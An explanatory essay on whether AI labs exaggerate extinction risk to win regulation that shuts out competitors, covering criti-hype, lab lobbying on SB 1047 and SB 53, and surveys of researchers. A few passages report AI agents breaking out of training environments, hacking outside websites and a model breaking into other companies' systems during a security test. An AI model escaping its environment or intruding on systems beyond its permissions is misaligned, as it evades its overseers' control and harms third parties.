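# The claim that AI labs hype extinction risk for regulatory capture

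## What are the labs accused of, and what is criti-hype?

Since 2023 the heads of several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have warned that AI could kill all humans. Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and other prominent computer scientists answer that the labs play up this danger to win rules that would shut out their competitors. Economists call that outcome regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has used its influence to make regulation serve it instead of the public. A related but broader complaint, criti-hype, is that critics who warn of a technology's vast power repeat its sellers' claims and so help to sell it.

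Although businesses usually complain about regulation, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek it, because a government can keep newcomers out of a market in ways a company alone cannot. Suppose a government requires a licence to train large AI models, and an applicant needs a team of lawyers and security engineers to get one. A company with billions in revenue can hire the team, while a start-up may give up. The licence then acts as a moat, a lasting barrier against competitors. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would have an even harder time, since they cannot control what strangers do with a model after its release. Many of the accusers call these models "open source", and LeCun and Ng say they worry most about what will happen to them.

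### The accusation since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for regulation. He proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs".

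Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published the sentence that most of the later argument refers to. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that reducing the danger that AI wipes out humanity should be "a global priority", as it should be for other large dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and many academics signed it. The CAIS statement proposes no policy and doesn't mention licences or open-weight models, so anyone who reads it as a bid for particular rules has to rely on other things its signatories said and did, such as Altman's testimony.

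Ng made that connection in October 2023. He co-founded Google Brain, which Google later merged into DeepMind, and once taught Altman at Stanford. Business Insider reported that Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists had used that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage the open-source community, and he singled out licensing as the policy that could crush innovation.

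That December, Ng made the argument at more length in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, which also covers the incentives of groups other than the labs. He wrote that large companies want licensing or burdensome reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, that non-profits can raise money to fight threats they invented, and that individuals who warn loudly gain visibility and speaking fees. He also granted that some of the people who spread these fears are sincere, which others tend to leave out when they repeat the charge.

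Ng did not oppose regulation as such. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a car. Governments sensibly regulate the car, and nobody proposes to regulate motors by horsepower. On this view, lawmakers should regulate applications such as medical devices, loan underwriting and self-driving cars, but not the underlying models, whatever their size. He wanted the strictest duties to fall on the products with the largest reach, which would mostly be those of large companies. The dispute is therefore over which rules to have. Rules on applications would burden whoever sells to the public, while rules on training would burden whoever develops models, including people who give them away.

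On 29 October 2023, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post quoted by Futurism. In the same post, as DailyAI reproduced it, he told the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that they were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open research. LeCun feared that a handful of companies in China and on the American West Coast would control "people's entire digital diet". He had a stake in the matter too. Meta released the weights of its main models, and none of its leaders had signed the CAIS statement.

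Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which did not fit a big-tech conspiracy. According to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), LeCun answered Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models.

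The accusation has come back with nearly every round of warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. A month later Anthropic reported that attackers had used AI to run a large cyberattack with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun responded, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would disadvantage open models. His response extended the charge from extinction to cyberattacks, which are far less severe, and outsiders can in principle check reports of them.

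The latest round began on 8 September 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in a public post and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. The post reached 150 million views. Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng responded on Bloomberg TV that the industry had stoked such fears earlier in the boom, for publicity and to shape regulation, and was doing so again. Constantin also wrote that her outlet, The Next Web, had looked into the wave of posts that followed Coxon's and found people imitating one another, with no sign of coordination. That counts against an organised campaign, but it does not rule out that companies made use of a wave they had not started.

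### Three claims in one accusation

The accusation bundles together three claims, and people who repeat it seldom say which of them they mean:

- The labs gain from the warnings.
- The labs warn in order to gain.
- The warnings are false.

The labs would plausibly gain from some rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complex certification process would require. Start-ups and open-source developers mostly do not. How much the labs would gain depends on the details of the rules. A rule that exempts small developers would do little to protect the labs from competition, and a rule that delays the labs' own products may hurt them more than anyone else.

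Even if AI labs gain from warning about extinction, that doesn't show that they warn for that reason. A smoke alarm maker profits from a law that requires smoke alarms, but it may have asked for the law because houses burn down. LeCun accepts this distinction for Hinton and Bengio, who he says help the labs "inadvertently." To show that Altman or Amodei warn *in order to* gain, a critic needs evidence about conduct, such as what they said before they had anything to sell or what their companies did when legislators proposed binding rules.

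Ng argues separately that the warnings are false. He told the Senate forum that he saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction, and that most arguments for one amount to "it could happen". Whether he is right doesn't depend on whether the executives are sincere. The warnings could also be hype without being entirely false, since a company can exaggerate a danger that is real but small.

Not all the accusers make all three claims. Ng defends all three, with an exception for sincere individuals. LeCun also defends all three, but only about the three executives. Others claim that the labs gain but take no position on the other two claims, and their view is often closer to the criti-hype critique than to the accusation of regulatory capture.

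### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a February 2021 essay titled *You're Doing It Wrong*. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) summarizes the concept as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype around the technology it attacks. A company tells customers and investors that its product can do astonishing things. A critic believes the company and warns that the results will be terrible. The public has then heard about the product's powers twice, the second time from someone with nothing to sell, and nobody has asked whether the product works.

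Vinsel wrote before ChatGPT, and his examples came from criticism of social media. One was Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which describes technology companies that use personal data to predict and steer people's behaviour. Another was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary in which former employees of such companies explain how feeds manipulate their users. The companies also told advertisers that they could predict and steer behaviour. If targeted advertising works much less well than the companies claim, Zuboff and the film-makers have helped to market it.

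Criti-hype doesn't require a bad motive. Its writers are typically sincere and even hostile to the business in question; Zuboff, for example, wanted to restrain the companies. Vinsel faults such critics for credulity, whereas the capture charge is that executives are scheming. The two ideas overlapped early, though. LeCun (2023) recommended Vinsel's essay on X in February of that year, eight months before he accused the labs of capture, and described criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology". A Vice podcast also discussed the essay in an episode about AI, with the suggestion that people foretell ruin "when they're selling something", a motive that Vinsel's idea doesn't require.

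Criti-hype can do damage when legislators act on it, because the resulting law may miss the harms that the real technology causes. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* gives the example of emotion AI, software that supposedly reads people's feelings from their faces or voices. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, which would require the software to be very powerful. But emotion AI can harm people without being powerful, for example when an employer uses it to screen job applicants. Campaigners had to push to refocus the Act on harms of that kind.

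Calling a warning criti-hype, however, assumes that the seller's claims are inflated. If the technology really has the power its maker advertises, a critic who believes the maker is simply well informed. Someone therefore has to check each product's capabilities before applying the label. For AI, the results of such checks have been mixed. The Associated Press reported that by September 2026, AI agents from leading labs had broken out of their training environments and hacked into outside websites. These incidents fall far short of extinction, but they did happen, and a critic who cites them is not just repeating the labs' marketing.

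### Danger as a sales pitch

The criti-hype argument about AI has two common versions, which Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, combined as early as 2023. She called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that large technology companies were using to promote their products. She and others also argued that this belief drew attention away from harms such as copyright theft and lost jobs.

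The fullest recent statement of the promotional version is *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, by Serazio (2026), a communication scholar at Boston College. He notes that AI is enormously expensive, that its business model is still speculative, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that investors will pay record prices only for the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Coxon had insisted in his resignation post that the warning was no marketing stunt. Serazio replies that a warning can be both alarm and advertisement. He writes that the hand-wringing is part of the sale, "intentional or not", and accepts that the risks may still be real.

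This is a reasonable account of why a warning need not scare investors off, but there is less evidence that it explains what sells AI. Serazio himself studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The companies advertised help with things like a book club or a fan letter. Investors may respond to different things than viewers do, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at whether talk of extinction had driven investment and found no evidence that it had. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, while the talk was spreading. They argue that a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both, by impressing investors and frightening people who had not thought much about AI before.

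### Danger as a distraction

The other version holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said people were talking about existential risk again while "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today". She pointed out that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. The report also mentions other subjects that the companies might be glad to avoid, including surveillance, the environmental impact of data centres and the hacking incidents. The hacking incidents fit awkwardly on that list because people who fear a loss of control over AI cite them as evidence.

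The distraction accusation is also hard to reconcile with the capture accusation. Ng argues that the labs spread fear because it produces regulation, while many who make the distraction argument think the fear *prevents* regulation by turning lawmakers' attention to machines that do not exist yet. Both can be true if the labs want strict rules for future models and lax ones for present products. Otherwise, a new AI law would support one accusation and undercut the other, and a critic who makes both should say which laws would count against either. Swoboda and colleagues add that using fear as a distraction would be dangerous for a company, because a frightened public is likely to ask for more regulation of everything.

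Part of the distraction argument is a claim about psychology, which two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They assigned people to read five news items about existential risks from AI, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

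The extinction stories raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Their rating of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the later rise was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. If people had a fixed amount of attention for AI risks, concern about present harms should have fallen correspondingly. Participants also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

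One result does point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional 0.05 cut-off for significance. The third study was larger, with 4,800 participants, and each person rated every statement rather than one chosen at random, as in the second. It found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The drop in the second study was therefore probably noise, though one failed replication does not make that certain.

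These experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about whether extinction crowds out other issues in newspapers and legislatures. An editor who runs a story on extinction may have no room for one on hiring software, so readers would never see the second story. Hoes and Gilardi could not detect this effect because they compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing. Ng's version of the complaint was about Congress, whose leaders have "limited bandwidth" for AI and may use it on the wrong problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human-like, also treats the effects on funding, agenda-setting and regulators' attention as open. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that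 influential governance agendas can hide documented harms.

The evidence on institutions is patchy and mostly unfavourable to the distraction argument. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement, and the California governor's decision to sign bills against deepfakes but veto one aimed at catastrophic risk. They also cite search data and funding records in which interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. Their co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. None of this evidence shows what legislators would have done with their time if nobody had mentioned extinction. The paper also accepts that there are some real trade-offs. For instance, removing biased and toxic material from training data is a priority on some accounts of present harm,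 but may do nothing to stop an AI system from escaping human control.

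## Does the labs' record on regulation fit the charge?

If the labs warn of extinction to shut out competitors, they should support rules that would have that effect. Legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington have proposed several such rules since 2023, and the labs have taken positions on most of them.

### How a safety rule becomes a moat

Much of the cost of a safety rule is fixed. A company has to write the documents, hire the testers and secure its servers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If this costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a firm that takes in $10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. The large firm might therefore welcome the rule, because having one less competitor could be worth more to it than $10 million.

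Legislators can change this result by exempting small developers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would rarely train a model that expensive, so it would usually owe nothing. Compliance would add a tenth to the cost of a $100 million training run.

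SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, adds a revenue threshold. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the full duties apply to developers that use an extraordinary amount of computing power and earn over $500 million a year. If those duties cost $10 million, a firm just above the line would pay 2% of its revenue, and the $10 billion firm would still pay 0.1%. The gap has shrunk from a thousandfold to twentyfold, and the companies on both sides of it can now afford lawyers. A smaller company that reaches the computing threshold only has to publish a short report, which covers such things as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

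Thresholds do not satisfy open-weight developers, because many of them build on models trained by larger companies. Supporters of SB 1047 pointed out in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a company could still release a covered model's weights after testing them for safety. But the bill also covered harm from modified versions, and the original developer stayed responsible unless whoever modified the model spent more than $10 million doing so. A cautious company might therefore keep the weights private, and a start-up that had planned to use them would lose its model even though the bill placed no duty on it.

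### Baptists, bootleggers and two kinds of capture

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance of Baptists and bootleggers behind laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because they sold more when the legal shops were shut. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in June 2023. Andreessen cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit if the government protected them from start-ups and open source as the bootleggers.

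Someone can sincerely support regulation and also stand to gain from it. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing and auditing he wants the government to require of everyone.

Yandle's bootleggers wanted the ban to pass. An industry can also capture regulation by getting weak rules, no rules, or a mild national law that overrides stricter local ones. A lab that wants high barriers to entry should push for strict bills, while a lab that wants weak rules should fight them. Warnings of extinction help make the case for strict bills, so they are awkward for a lab that opposes them.

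People who follow AI policy closely have mostly worried about weak rules. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a paper by Wei, Ezell and colleagues that appeared at the 2024 AIES conference on AI ethics, draws on 17 interviews with policy experts from government, universities and civil society. The lead author held the interviews in January and February 2024, and the researchers approached nobody then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three raised the use of policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The other said that AI companies had yet to make a commercial success of their products and so weren't trying to protect themselves from competition.

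That last reason is weaker now that Anthropic has reported two profitable quarters. The sample was also small, and the interviews came before the fight over SB 1047. Even so, some of the experts had watched the lobbying they described from inside Congress. The channels of influence they named most often were agenda-setting (in 15 of the 17 interviews) and direct advocacy (13). Most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

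A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), looked for capture in the news. It sorted the ways companies influence or evade regulation into 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and political donations to "ethics washing" and disregard for existing law. Pairs of researchers then read 100 articles and marked 249 instances of these mechanisms. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the researchers had compiled, and 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three global AI summits between 2023 and 2025. About half the articles also contained an argument that served to justify the companies' conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15).

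Birhane and colleagues list eleven such arguments. All favour fewer, later or softer rules, and the danger of extinction is not among them. If fear of extinction were the industry's main lobbying tool, it should have turned up, particularly in coverage of the first summit, which the British government devoted to severe risks. But the researchers were looking for companies resisting oversight, so they may have missed a company that asked for more of it. Before discussion, the two readers of an article agreed on no mechanism in 35 cases out of 100. The study also does not measure how much capture there is.

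### OpenAI

OpenAI was lobbying to soften rules before Altman asked the Senate for licences. In September 2022 it sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system under the planned AI Act. The journalist Billy Perrigo published the paper in Time in June 2023. In the same month as his Senate testimony, Altman also told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

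SB 1047 was a clearer test, because one of its sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Altman had signed the centre's statement on extinction, but in August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author to oppose it. Kwon argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should make such rules instead. A year later, when the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to European or federal commitments.

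A preference for federal rules would explain both letters, but not what Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release powerful models. Two years earlier he had proposed a federal agency to license them. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's venture firm became main funders of Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to spend against politicians who favour strict AI laws. Brockman gave as an individual, but few people's interests are closer to OpenAI's.

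Altman changed direction again in the summer of 2026. He proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries and could deny those that fell short access to frontier models and markets. This would suit a company that wanted barriers to competition, but there is another explanation for the timing. In July an OpenAI model broke into other companies' systems during a security test, and Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same month, OpenAI signed a letter supporting open-weight models, although it mainly sells closed ones. That is hard to reconcile with LeCun's charge that Altman wants to ban open-weight models.

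OpenAI has supported strict rules in speeches and proposals, but has opposed them or tried to soften them when they came close to becoming law. Its record therefore fits an attempt to keep regulation weak better than an attempt to keep competitors out with strict rules. The main evidence for the latter is its 2023 licensing proposal, which it did not stick to.

### Anthropic

Anthropic is the better candidate for the original charge, because it has supported actual bills. Its support for SB 1047 came late and with conditions. In July 2024 it asked legislators to remove a planned regulator and to limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which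 supports candidates who want AI safeguards and competes with the group Brockman funds.

SB 53 placed little extra burden on Anthropic. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic first published a policy of that kind in 2023. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. This may well have been part of the bill's appeal to Anthropic. But the competitors SB 53 binds most tightly are OpenAI, Google and Meta, so it does little to keep start-ups out.

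In 2026 Amodei asked for more regulation, proposing a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day. Axios compared the proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In late July he called for mandatory safety tests, and for tighter controls on advanced chips and on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's output. The controls were meant to slow Chinese open-weight developers, one of which had just released Kimi K3, a model that matched the best American ones. They would hurt a direct competitor of Anthropic's, so the charge of seeking barriers has some substance here. Amodei did not ask for a blanket ban on such models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

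On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would check the labs' models. Some state AI laws would no longer apply.

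Advocates of AI safety were furious. They compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill before Congress since July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explained that the FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that self-certified evaluators would compete to sell the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also require a court to weigh the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, but not the harm of releasing the model. Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions on security and on models that escape control.

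Within a few months, Anthropic had asked for two very different kinds of agency, one that could block a model on its first day and one that would first have to win a lawsuit. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. In late November, Amodei again asked for licensed evaluators and for the government to have the power to block models, including those a lab uses only internally.

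The draft would have done little to keep competitors out. A start-up can buy a cheap audit as easily as Anthropic can, and the limits on blocking would protect every developer. The company seems to have written it out of fear of what the government might do to it, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz came to the same conclusion. Anthropic's record up to October fits capture through barriers better than OpenAI's does, though the barriers were low, while the draft fits capture through weak rules. I would give the draft more weight, since legislators work from drafts and not from essays.

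### Google, Meta and Nvidia

Google opposed SB 1047 and signed the open-weights letter. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. He based it on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Developers would at first submit their models for review voluntarily, but review could later become a condition of selling in the American market. This proposal most resembles what Stigler described, since the companies funding the body would be in a good position to influence its standards. But the federal government had already intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay new frontier models, so Hassabis may simply have wanted more predictable rules. Google's conduct so far fits capture through weak rules, and its proposal could become a barrier to entry if Congress adopted it without strong oversight.

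Some of the largest AI companies play down the danger. Meta opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and funded its own political committees. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that people will be safer if powerful AI is widely available than if a few companies and governments control it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI developers use, organised the open-weights letter and argues that open models help defenders against cyberattacks. The charge of using fear to raise barriers does not fit either company, and if their lobbying amounts to capture, it works by keeping rules weak.

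### Slowing down without a rule

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He also wanted the government to waive antitrust law so that the labs could coordinate (reported in Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Without a waiver, competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking the law.

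David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that they were the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quoted him telling them to stop pretending they needed an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". He also told them to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability, which lets people harmed by a product sue its maker.

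Whether a lab slows down on its own is a good test of motive, because doing so puts it at a disadvantage and gives it no protection from competitors. The labs reply that they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but a lab that does so alone falls behind, and the others build the dangerous system anyway. The reply is reasonable, though it also gives a company an excuse to carry on as before. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated slowdown was genuine.

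The legal worry, at least, was real. By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relied on the companies' public statements. But Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, which suggests that the law was not stopping every kind of slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

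On 30 November Anthropic did part of what Sacks had suggested. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause in AI development, but he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

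The delay will do much less for safety than its length suggests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) thought this estimate slightly too low and noted that Anthropic's research would continue during the delay. He expected more from another of Amodei's commitments, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop the next. He estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research.

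The six-week delay is modest evidence that Amodei means what he says. A company that cared only about its lead would not give up six weeks of it, although Anthropic may also gain in reputation just as it prepares to sell shares. The delay also supports half of Sacks's argument, because it shows that a lab can slow down without a new law. But if a six-week delay by one lab gives the world two or three days, a lab that sincerely feared extinction would have good reason to ask for rules that bind its competitors too.

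## Who warns of extinction without a stake in the labs?

A company's interests cannot explain why people outside the industry warn of extinction, even if they might explain why its executives do. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) relies on this point in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which calls the capture charge and related claims "clearly false". He argues that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried as experts who have one, and that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

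### The signatories of 2023

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the CAIS statement alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning. The Decoder also listed as signatories Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook together. Bengio and Russell were university professors. But Norvig had spent about two decades at Google, and Hinton had left the company only in the month the statement was published, so not every signatory was clearly an insider or an outsider.

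The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to help. It confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so the names are genuine. Because only people who agree with an open letter sign it, the statement can show that some eminent outsiders are worried, but finding out what share of researchers agree with them would take a survey.

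Hinton is the outsider people cite most, partly because he replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely. In Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks*, he later called it "a myth" that an honest scientist had to leave Google to tell the truth. He said he left because he was 75 and could no longer program effectively, and that being able to talk more freely was a bonus.

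Alexander writes that Hinton quit Google to raise awareness full-time, which makes the departure sound more heroic than it was. Hinton's example still answers Ng, because he keeps warning about extinction now that Google no longer pays him. Fortune reports that he puts the chance of AI wiping out humans at 10% to 20% once superintelligence exists.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, has led four surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Alexander relies on the latest. Its 1,580 respondents had presented papers at large AI conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would either wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The first figure includes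 anyone who expects humans to survive but lose all say over their future, so the share who see at least a 10% chance of literal extinction is probably smaller.

According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 survey each saw one of three versions of the question. One asked how likely future AI advances were to cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Another asked the same about the next 100 years, and the third asked how likely human inability to control AI was to cause such an outcome. The share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more ranged from 41% to 51%, depending on the wording.

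*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the first version had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. At least half of those respondents thought the chance was 5% or lower, and a minority with high estimates pulled up the mean. The version about loss of control had a median of 10%, which is odd because a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster with any cause. Most respondents were evidently giving rough impressions.

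Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) drew responses from only about 15% of the researchers invited in 2023. A reader objected in a comment that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey. If half of the respondents put the chance at 10% or more, but only a quarter of the non-respondents would have, the share for everyone invited would be about 29%, which is much less than half but still a lot of researchers.

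Self-selection can be strong. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to differences in wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. A general survey about the future of AI should attract a less skewed group than an event about extinction.

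Some researchers object to the survey's question about extinction. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it because the survey didn't say how extinction would happen. Grace replied, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk. Van Erven's objection is a good reason not to treat 5% or 16% as measuring the danger. It gives less support to the capture charge, because the important fact there is that so many people outside the labs are worried at all.

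Alexander's figures pool academics with company researchers, so they don't establish his claim that outsiders are *just as* concerned as insiders. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from frontier labs and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities, which is a step in many arguments for extinction. The lab researchers may have known more, since they see models before release, or they may have absorbed their employers' expectations, and 25 interviews are too few to tell which.

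Many academics reject the warnings. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of 327 members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, in which only 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war. It also quotes the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, an independent supporter of the capture charge, who called the CAIS statement "openly regulatory interference".

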